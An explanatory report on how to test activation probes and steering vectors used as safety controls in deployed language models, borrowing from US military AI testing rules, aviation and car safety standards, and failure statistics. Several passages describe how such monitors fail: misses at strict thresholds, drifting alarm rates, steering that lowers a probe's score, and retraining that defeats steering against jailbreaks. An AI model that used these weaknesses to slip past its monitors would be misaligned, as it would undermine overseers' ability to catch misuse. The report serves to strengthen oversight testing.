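# Test and evaluation standards for probes and steering interventions in deployed neural networks

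## What probes and steering do, and what is claimed for them

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that never appear in its output. Developers now work directly with activations through probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score for some property, such as harmful intent. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. An internal control is a probe or steering intervention that runs as part of a deployed model.

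Several large companies have built such controls. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Anthropic has designed a system for Claude in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computation. A developer who says that such a control works may be making any of at least seven claims, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

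### From tokens to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. An attention block gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then computes an update from that vector alone and adds that too. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

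An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Researchers usually mean the same thing by "representation", "hidden state" or "residual stream". Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a vector from a middle layer carries what the earlier layers contributed, and any change to it passes into every later layer.

### How a probe computes a score

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias:

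s = w · h + b

In a model whose activations have only three numbers, a request might produce the activation h = (2, 1, 1.5). If the probe's weights w are (0.5, −1, 2) and its bias b is −1, the score is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (2 × 1.5) − 1 = 2. Most probes then apply a sigmoid, a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and here it turns 2 into 0.88. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.8, this request raises an alarm. A second request with the activation (1, 2, 0.5) scores −1.5, or 0.18 after the sigmoid, and does not raise an alarm.

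Real probes do the same sum over longer vectors. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,377 parameters for a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. To train a probe, a developer collects texts with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", runs the model over them and records the activations at one layer. The developer then adjusts the probe's weights until its scores fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

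A request has many tokens, so the developer must decide how to combine their scores. Averaging over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. Taking the highest single score avoids that, but then one odd token can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, some probes average the scores over a short sliding window and use the highest average.

### How steering changes an activation

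The usual steering rule, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, is a plain addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the intervention. Developers usually compute v by contrasting activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an early case in which researchers subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and used the difference to shift the sentiment of a model's text. Later methods average over many examples.

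In the three-number model, suppose the average activation is (1, 3, 0) over polite answers and (1, 1, 2) over rude ones. The difference v is (0, 2, −2). With α = 0.5, the first request's activation moves from (2, 1, 1.5) to (2, 2, 0.5), and the remaining layers compute from the new activation. A negative α pushes towards rudeness. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a full-scale example. It scaled v to length one and added it at layer 40 at every token position, which left half of the network to act on the change.

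The addition is exact, but its consequences are hard to predict. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the later layers' computation. Probes and steering can also interfere with each other, so a developer who uses both has to test them together. If the toy probe reads the steered activation (2, 2, 0.5), its score drops from 2 to −1 and the alarm disappears, although the user's request has not changed.

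### Why developers use them

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost much less to run than the obvious alternative, a text monitor. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it, and running one on every exchange is expensive. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues matched the accuracy of text monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at a factor of about a million, and Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, put it at about 760,000 for one pairing of probe and monitor. The saving depends on attaching the probe to the model that writes the text, because running a separate model just to obtain activations loses most of it.

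Probes take so little compute that a developer can run many of them at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small activation classifiers together inside standard serving software and kept 97–98% of the software's normal throughput.

A probe can also flag a harmful response before it is finished, because it can score each token as it appears. The best all-round probe that Guan and colleagues tested typically raised its first alarm about 14% of the way through a harmful response. A specialised text monitor in the same test raised its first alarm at about 3% and caught slightly more harmful responses.

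Probes also have no access to information that the text lacks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues formally that because the model computes its activations from its input, a monitor with that input and unlimited ability to analyse it could do at least as well as any probe. Probes are useful because no such monitor exists that runs on as little compute.

Steering appeals for a similar reason, since a developer can apply it without retraining the model. In a matched comparison by Guan and colleagues, however, a standard training method gave stronger protection than any of three steering methods, and steering was competitive mainly when good training data were scarce.

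### Counting a probe's errors

Suppose a developer tests a probe, at a fixed threshold, on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 80%, and the miss rate is the other 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The share of alarms that are false is much higher, at 50 out of 130, or 38%, and the two are easy to confuse. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. A probe's operating point is the threshold the developer chooses and the error rates that result.

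Researchers more often report a figure that involves no threshold at all. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ that of the harmless one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.5 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are four pairs to compare. The harmful request wins three and ties one, so AUROC is 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

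To choose a threshold, a developer needs a calibration set, which is data kept apart from both the training data and the final test. For a 5% false-positive rate, the developer scores the harmless cases in that set and puts the threshold where 5% of them exceed it. The rate will stay the same in real use only if the inputs resemble the calibration set. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or calibrate a control and the data it processes in use, such as longer documents, another language, or reworded requests from attackers.

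### What "it works" can mean

For a probe, the statement can mean that:

- it ranks cases well, with harmful ones mostly above harmless ones;
- it raises alarms at the stated rates once someone fixes the threshold;
- it detects the property it is named for, and not something that merely tends to come with it.

For steering, it can mean that:

- behaviour changes;
- the named concept causes the change;
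- the model's other abilities survive.

The seventh claim, made for both probes and steering, is that the previous six hold across the operating conditions, which are the inputs, model versions, serving software and uses for which the developer says the control works.

A high AUROC does not show that a probe will catch most cases at a low false-positive rate. AUROC averages over every pair of positive and negative cases, whereas a strict false-positive rate depends on the few negative cases that score highest. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their best design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The best text monitor caught 55%. Gao reports a worse result, in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38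 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Catching none is a poor result even for a sample this small, which was two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

A probe's stated false alarm rate can also be wrong. One probe in the comparison by Guan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.982, but thresholds meant to give false alarm rates of 1% and 5% gave 3.9% and 19.0% on the test data. An operator who had hired reviewers based on the intended rates would have had almost four times as many false alarms to review as expected.

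The claim about the named property is harder to check, because a probe that has learned a correlate can pass any test in which the correlate is also present. When McKenzie and colleagues asked a language model to write high-stakes and low-stakes examples for their training data, it used telltale words, so a probe could have learned to detect words like "minor" or "trivial" instead of the stakes. They changed how they generated the examples and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove those it could classify from such words. This removes the correlates that a word count can find, but subtler ones, such as tone or topic, may remain.

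Even the modest claim that steering changes behaviour needs testing. Guan and colleagues measured how often a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training) succeeded against three models. The average success rate was 41.1% without steering and 40.7% with a contrastive vector like the one in the toy example, so the vector hardly affected behaviour even though it changed the activations. Flow-based steering, a more elaborate method, lowered the rate to 30.8%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 20.5% to 28.1%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.659 to 0.616. Mathematics scores barely moved and programming scores rose, so a developer who had tested only those two skills would have reported no damage.

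A change in behaviour also doesn't establish what caused it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists some rival explanations for an apparent success: the vector may disrupt the model in general, carry an artefact of how it was built, or simply make the model disagree with the user. If a model steered away from flattery gives fewer flattering answers, any of these could be the reason. Telling them apart requires comparisons with other vectors.

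*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends pairing every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. This is difficult for an internal control because those conditions include more than what users type. A change to the model can matter as much as a change in user input. After Guan and colleagues trained their models further on harmless data, the jailbreak succeeded 60.2% of the time against the same flow-based steering. Serving software can matter too, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* included a run with no steering (α = 0), where any difference from the original answers had to come from elsewhere in the system.

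### Verification and validation

The older engineering distinction between verification and validation helps here. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, and validation as proof that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) applies both terms to AI and notes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the system's users and the context of use.

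Suppose the specification for the probe in the table requires at least 80% recall and at most a 5% false-positive rate on that set of 1,100 requests. The probe meets both requirements, so the developer has verified the control. The probe may still not help to prevent cyberattacks. Real attackers might spread a request over several innocent-looking messages, while the test set contains only blunt requests. Or a 5% false-positive rate on real traffic might produce more alarms than anyone can review. Repeating the same test would reveal neither problem, because both are flaws in the specification.

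Error rates on a fixed dataset are easier to specify and check than a claim that a probe "detects deception". NIST's outline notes that some objectives are hard to turn into testable criteria. It also says that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof, is not generally achievable for large models, so most findings about them will be probabilistic.

Validation is also difficult in practice because the company that built the model understands it in depth but may not know how resellers and their customers use it. The customers know how they use the model but lack the technical insight to validate it. This is a particular problem for an internal control, because a customer who sees only the model's text cannot inspect the activations the control depends on.

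## How the US military tests autonomous systems

The US Department of Defense has the same split between builder and user, since contractors build most of the systems its units operate. It has therefore written rules on who must test an AI-enabled system, what access the testers need and what must happen when the system changes. A developer who wants to show that an internal control works could borrow much from these rules, although they were not written for probes or steering vectors.

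### What the rules cover

Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, in which military testers find out whether a system does its job under realistic conditions. Two DoD guidebooks give advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025; "the AI guidebook") and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025; "the autonomy guidebook").

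An autonomous weapon covered by the directive must pass two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development, they check that the test plans match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Before fielding, they check that testing is complete, and the developer must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who directed the department's emerging capabilities policy office, defended this exclusion by saying that other policies govern those systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, although it lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must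 consider. The autonomy guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. A chatbot with a misuse probe would therefore fall outside both the manual and the guidebook, even if the department bought it. The manual was meant for components like the probe alone, which is a classifier that learns from labelled examples.

### From a mission to a set of tests

The AI guidebook describes a detector that samples the air and uses machine learning to recognise chemical agents. Before testing it, the team has to establish who will use it, where, and what they will do when it sounds an alarm. The manual requires testers to define this operational space and explain why their evidence supports performance across all of it. The requirements must also be testable. The AI guidebook warns against "Detects targets as well as humans" because it doesn't specify whether the machine has to match the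 best human or the average one.

The team then chooses its measures. If the contract rewards only a high detection rate, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may rise until the detector is unusable. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because a model that always predicts "no terrorist attack" would be right 99.99999% of the time but miss every attack. The manual requires accuracy, recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), plus measures tailored to the mission. It sets no general pass mark like those in aviation. Each programme has to decide how many misses and false alarms it can accept, and under the AI guidebook, testers should check that the developer's choice fits what commanders need.

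The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure the model consistently. The fourth, the independent test set, shares no examples with the others, and the developers never see it. It contains both ordinary and unfamiliar cases, allows for erroneous inputs, and should grow over time. A probe's calibration set belongs with the tuning data in this scheme.

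Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Twenty conditions with four settings each already give about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the autonomy guidebook puts the number for a real autonomous system in the billions to trillions. The standard remedy is experimental design, which picks a small set of combinations that still reveals the effect of each condition. Take a camera that has to work by day and night, in dry weather and rain, and at short and long range. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings:

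| Test | Light | Weather | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Short |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Long |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Long |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Short |

Testers use the results to estimate how the camera would perform in the four combinations they skipped. The AI guidebook expresses doubt that this works for machine learning, because the method assumes that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. A camera that fails only when night, rain and long range coincide would pass all four tests. Aircraft behavior can also change abruptly, but testers know from physics to look near the speed of sound, and no comparable theory predicts where a neural network will fail. The guidebook therefore recommends separate tests of average and worst-case performance. Experimental design may be enough for average performance, but for the worst case, testers search for failures and use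 each result to choose the next input.

The autonomy guidebook advises starting with large batches of simulations on one component, such as a target detector and its camera. The simulations show the conditions in which the component always fails, easily succeeds or has an uncertain outcome, and testers use their expensive, realistic tests on the uncertain conditions. If the realistic results disagree with the simulation, testers correct the simulation and run it again. They add components until they are testing the whole system, which then goes into operational testing in war games or training exercises. Since no single method gives enough evidence, the team combines the results into an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe and effective enough for a stated use.

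The guidebook also describes a team that examined a neural-network-controlled drone after it had gone through the mandatory safety processes and just before its flight tests. Using a method for identifying how each control action could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the problems were in the handover between the human and the machine, which testing the network alone would not have covered.

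### Access to a model's internals

The manual requires the programme manager to make trained models and the developer's datasets available to the test team. Testers also help shape the contract so that it gives them the model's architecture, trained parameters and training methods in enough detail to evaluate the developer's results.

According to the AI guidebook, checking a model's outputs is not enough, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and the model may pass by luck. To predict how it will do elsewhere, they need assurance that it is "making decisions for the right reasons". The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a car whose vision system seems to recognise stop signs but responds to a certain shade of red. A test that used only real stop signs would never reveal the mistake. A probe meant to detect harmful intent has the same fault if it has learned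 telltale words instead.

Contractors may still withhold training data and model details that they regard as valuable intellectual property. The AI guidebook acknowledges that the government will sometimes be unable even to query a model separately from the system around it. Testers then have to test the whole system for typical machine learning failures, such as large errors after small changes in input.

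Testers also have few methods for using this access. Most of the techniques in the AI guidebook relate inputs to outputs, for instance by removing part of an input and measuring how much the output changes. The autonomy guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records a system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and how it reaches its decisions. It acknowledges that resources for this are lacking and that the records may not be enough to make AI components understandable. Such records are easiest to read when engineers have built separate modules for perception and planning. A language model's activations are unlabeled, so a tester with access to them still needs a way to determine what they represent.

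### Components that watch other components

Both guidebooks recommend runtime assurance, a safeguard that resembles a probe. A monitor checks an AI component while it operates. If the component looks unreliable, the monitor switches control to a simpler, more dependable alternative or puts the system into a safe state. The monitor might check whether the current input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would sharply change the output.

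According to the AI guidebook, testers need to verify that:

- the monitor can tell in real time when the model is dependable and when it is not;
- the switch to the alternative, and back again, is timely and reliable;
- the alternative does the job adequately in the cases where it takes over;
- the parts do not produce harmful new behaviour in combination;
- a human who serves as the alternative can cope, given limits on attention and response time;
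- the whole arrangement works within the available power and cooling.

Most of this list applies directly to a misuse probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a second check. Testing the probe alone would leave out the handover and how well the second check handles the exchanges passed to it, which may be harder than average. The list does not specify an acceptable miss rate or false-positive rate.

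The guidebooks differ on how much a monitor helps. The autonomy guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the AI itself when a validated monitor is on board, because testers then have to show only that the system stays within set limits of risk. The AI guidebook stresses that a monitor adds new failure modes and makes testing harder. The autonomy guidebook's approach is reasonable for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, since a short program can compare the drone's position with the boundary and testers can validate that program separately. The guidebook appears to mean a monitor of this kind when it describes a deterministic wrapper, though it also calls defining the safety boundary a significant challenge. A misuse probe has no such boundary to check and is a learned classifier with its own errors, so a developer would need strong evidence about the probe before using it to justify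 testing the model less.

### When a change triggers new tests

The directive requires appropriate verification and testing of any change to a weapon after its initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers look for new operating states, or modes in which the weapon can run, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order further tests of each one. A change to the way the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The military service or agency that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, which can call for more testing even if the software stays the same.

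The manual takes a similar approach to systems other than weapons. Each programme has to write a monitoring plan and set criteria for retesting after fielding. Testers must consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it to run on another platform. They must also support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

Even routine updates need attention because retraining a model on new data changes its performance by an amount that is generally unpredictable, according to the AI guidebook. Performance can also drift without any update, as real conditions come to differ from the training data. For this reason, the guidebook recommends keeping diagnostic instruments in a system after fielding, although engineers normally remove them to save weight and power.

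None of these rules specifies how large a change must be to require a new test. The directive calls for "appropriate" testing, the manual leaves the criteria to the programme manager, and the AI guidebook states only that a revised model may need validating again. A programme could follow all of them and still set its threshold for retesting too high to catch a small but damaging update. The flow-based steering that Guan and colleagues tested stopped protecting models after further training on harmless data, a change that a lenient rule might well have classed as minor.

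### Criticisms and replies

Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether the directive's reviews take place. In a 2019 report, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review since the directive was first issued seven years earlier (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When asked at a briefing in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official said he could not comment on individual weapons. His answer did not make clear whether no weapon had needed a review or the department had kept the reviews secret.

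Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision at least made the process workable, with a flowchart of decisions and a working group to oversee it, but placed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The policy's scope is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

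The Defense Department's own Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in a framework that the AI guidebook cites, calls current test methods insufficient because they assume that a few test points can predict performance. The AI guidebook adds that the armed services had not yet published any procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models. The autonomy guidebook does not claim that its methods are sufficient.

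Staffing is also a concern, because continuous testing needs people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that issued the manual to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. Operational testing continued because the armed services have their own test agencies, but the cut reduced the central office that reviews their plans for major programmes. A few months earlier, that office had asked for testing to continue throughout a system's life.

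### What carries over to an internal control

Several of these requirements apply to probes with little change. An outside team could keep a test set that the probe's developers never see, look for worst cases as well as measure average performance, and test the probe on the compressed version of the model that users get. Testers need access to trained parameters even more than they do for a weapon, because they can't recompute a probe's scores without the model's activations. Steering changes the system itself, so by the directive's logic the whole model should be tested again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

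A chatbot can fall back to a safe state more easily than an aircraft because the service can stop an answer halfway, while an aircraft has to keep flying. Stopping answers this way frustrates some users whose requests are harmless.

Much of the rest depends on the system being physical. Testers of a chemical detector know whether they put the agent in the air, and observers on a test range can see which target a weapon hit. Nobody can directly observe a user's intent or a model's deception, so the labels in the test data may be wrong. The directive's retesting rules depend on engineers being able to list a system's operating states, which they can't do for a conversation. Experimental design works best with conditions that testers can set one at a time, such as light and range, but different wordings of a request don't fall along a natural scale.

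A military monitor can also be independent of the component it watches. A program that compares a drone's position with a boundary still works after engineers replace the drone's AI. But a single update to a neural network can change both its behaviour and the signal a probe uses to detect that behaviour.

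## How driving and aviation set numerical safety targets

Civil aviation has general numerical safety targets. Designers of a large airliner must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft will occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours. Chemical plants have similar limits for their emergency systems. A developer could set a limit for a probe, such as a maximum miss rate, but would then have to specify where it applies and collect enough evidence that the probe meets it. Civil engineers have long experience with both tasks, but much less experience doing them for machine learning.

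### Where a safety claim applies

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer claims a system works. For a driverless taxi, it might be dry city streets in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour. The idea comes from the car industry, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), and aviation later adopted it. An internal control's operating conditions serve the same purpose, but a chatbot has to process whatever text it receives, while a taxi can stay parked when it snows.

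The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to detect inputs that fall outside the domain and to keep the aircraft safe when they occur. Its March 2024 guidance describes this as relatively simple when the inputs are a few numbers or categories, but potentially much more complicated for images or natural language. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), for instance, demonstrates a method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose inputs are a few quantities such as relative altitude and climb rate. Engineers can divide these quantities into ranges and count which combinations their data include. For text, a developer can measure a prompt's length and language, but has no comparable list of the many ways an attacker might disguise a request.

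### Standards for automated cars

Under ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, engineers list the ways each component can fail and guard against them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. For example, low sun can make a car misjudge a lane marking even though its camera works and its software runs as intended. Similarly, when a probe misses a harmful request, every weight usually has its intended value, but the score still falls below the threshold.

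UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. Its central requirement is a safety case, the civil counterpart of the assurance argument in the US military's guidance. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 contains a universal pass mark, so developers must set and justify their own criteria. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) argues that all these standards assume engineers can list what might go wrong, which is hardest to do for the neural networks that drive best.

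ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in production vehicles. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A draft from August 2024 had a section on ISO's approach to metrics and thresholds.

Manufacturers can use all of these documents now, but ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

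### Aviation's numbers and its unfinished rules for AI

For large aeroplanes, the permitted frequency of a failure depends on its severity. The limit is one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures, one per ten million for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and one per 100,000 for major failures. Developers of ordinary aircraft software don't have to calculate a failure probability. They follow a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of an error get worse, and the strictest assurance level is A.

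EASA suggests a way to estimate a machine-learning model's probability of failure from its measured errors. The developer defines what counts as a failure, chooses a metric that captures it and measures the error on the development data. The developer then adds a margin for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error on those data and the error on new data. If the measured error is 2% and an analysis shows that the gap is at most one percentage point, the safety assessment should assume 3%. The developer then adjusts this figure for the rest of the system, because later processing may filter out some of the errors.

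The 3% is still an average, so if 90% of flights take place by day with an error of 0.5%, the error at night could be 25.5%. EASA therefore also has developers look for regions of the domain where errors are unusually high. It acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. At first, it will not accept machine-learning components that need either of the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, which rules out the most safety-critical functions.

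EASA also warns that duplicating a function improves reliability only if the duplicates make uncorrelated errors. The same is true of a misuse probe backed by a second check, since two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same requests.

None of these AI-specific rules is binding yet. EASA issued its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA also invited comments on a new version of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

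The aviation industry's own standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. Both organizations write technical standards for aviation. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

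### How many tests without a failure are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. The chance that it gets through n independent uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures wants to conclude that the true rate is below p, and to run at most a small risk, δ, of drawing that conclusion about a system that doesn't deserve it. The number of trials must therefore satisfy

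(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, the required number of trials is approximately 3/p. Gao's test of alarm thresholds included 38 harmful cases. By the same formula, if a monitor had caught all 38, the tester could have concluded with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was below about 7.6%.

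Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then requires 473 trials.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109. By the formula, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

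This is a lower bound, because a real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale.

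The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update that changes how the car drives breaks this assumption, as does moving the car from Arizona to Norway. In strict statistical terms, the count then restarts from zero. Updating the underlying language model has the same effect for a probe.

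Trials can just as easily fail to be independent. If a developer writes ten harmful requests and has a language model reword each one 30 times, a probe that catches one version of a request will probably catch most of the others, so the 300 test items may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. The trials must also come from the same mix of cases as real use, but attackers deliberately change that mix by searching for a wording that works and then repeating it.

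### Probability of failure on demand

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. One such system, the emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, is idle nearly all the time. Engineers call each occasion when it has to act a demand, and they rate the system by its average probability of failure on demand. If pressure reaches a dangerous level once every ten years, and the operator will accept an accident no more than once in 5,000 years, the system may fail on at most one demand in 500, or 0.2%.

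The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. The last column applies the formula above to the upper limit of each level.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

The plant in the example needs level 2. One misuse probe built for deployment missed 6.9% of harmful passages, a rate that falls within level 1, the least demanding level. Engineers would not rely on a level 1 device alone where a failure could kill many people. This comparison gives only a sense of scale. It does not qualify the probe for level 1, because the miss rate measures something different from the percentages that define the levels.

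The probabilities in the table mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. A repair may fix the valve, and a second valve will often work when the first does not. A probe's misses are systematic. If it misses a passage once, it will miss that passage in the same context every time at a fixed threshold, and so will a second copy of the probe. IEC 61508 has separate requirements for systematic faults, which cover how engineers design, review and test a system and apply even when the failure rate is low.

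The mix of demands is also unknown. The 6.9% miss rate applies to one set of harmful passages. Suppose 10% of real attacks use a disguise that the probe misses 80% of the time, and the rest resemble the test set. The same probe would then miss 14.2% of attacks overall, which is outside even level 1.

A plant's safety figure covers the whole safety function, from the pressure sensor to the valve, but a probe's miss rate covers only the step equivalent to the sensor. If a second check reviews the exchanges the probe flags and wrongly clears 10% of the harmful ones, the combined miss rate is 16.2%.

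The table applies only to systems that face no more than about one demand a year. For busier systems, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. At 100 harmful passages an hour, a probe with a 6.9% miss rate would let through about seven. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed passage does, which varies far more than the harm from an overpressure in a known tank.

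### Proving something about every level of fog

Each of these methods runs a finite number of tests, so some cases between them go untested. Formal verification can cover some of those cases for a small neural network. In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues applied it to networks that steer a simulated car using camera images. In their paper, "steering" means turning the car, not altering the networks' activations.

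They trained four networks, two for a highway and two for a city road with tighter bends. On each road, one network learned only from images in clear conditions and the other from clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour and failed if any part of it left the lane. It had 2.19 feet to spare on each side. They calculated that a wheel angle error of about 0.84 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, would use up that margin.

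To describe fog mathematically, they rendered the same view twice, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear)

The number s sets the amount of fog, from 0 for clear to 1 for full fog. Night and low sun are handled the same way. A method called bound propagation then calculates the range of wheel angles that the network could produce for any s between 0 and 1.

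Suppose a tiny network's output is max(0, 2s − 1) + max(0, 1 − s), where s is between 0 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2. The true maximum is only 1, because the two terms are never large together. Calculating the limit separately for each quarter of the range of s lowers it from 2 to 1.25. A limit calculated this way can be too high but never too low, so it proves that the output stays below 1.3 for every s, including values that nobody tried. Ghalan and colleagues used a tighter method and cut the range into 16 pieces.

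They applied the calculation at points all along the road and averaged the results, since a brief error that soon reverses does not push a car out of its lane. The city road had 133 points, so trying just ten fog levels at each would give 10¹³³ combinations, while the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor. They then compared its results with drives in the simulator.

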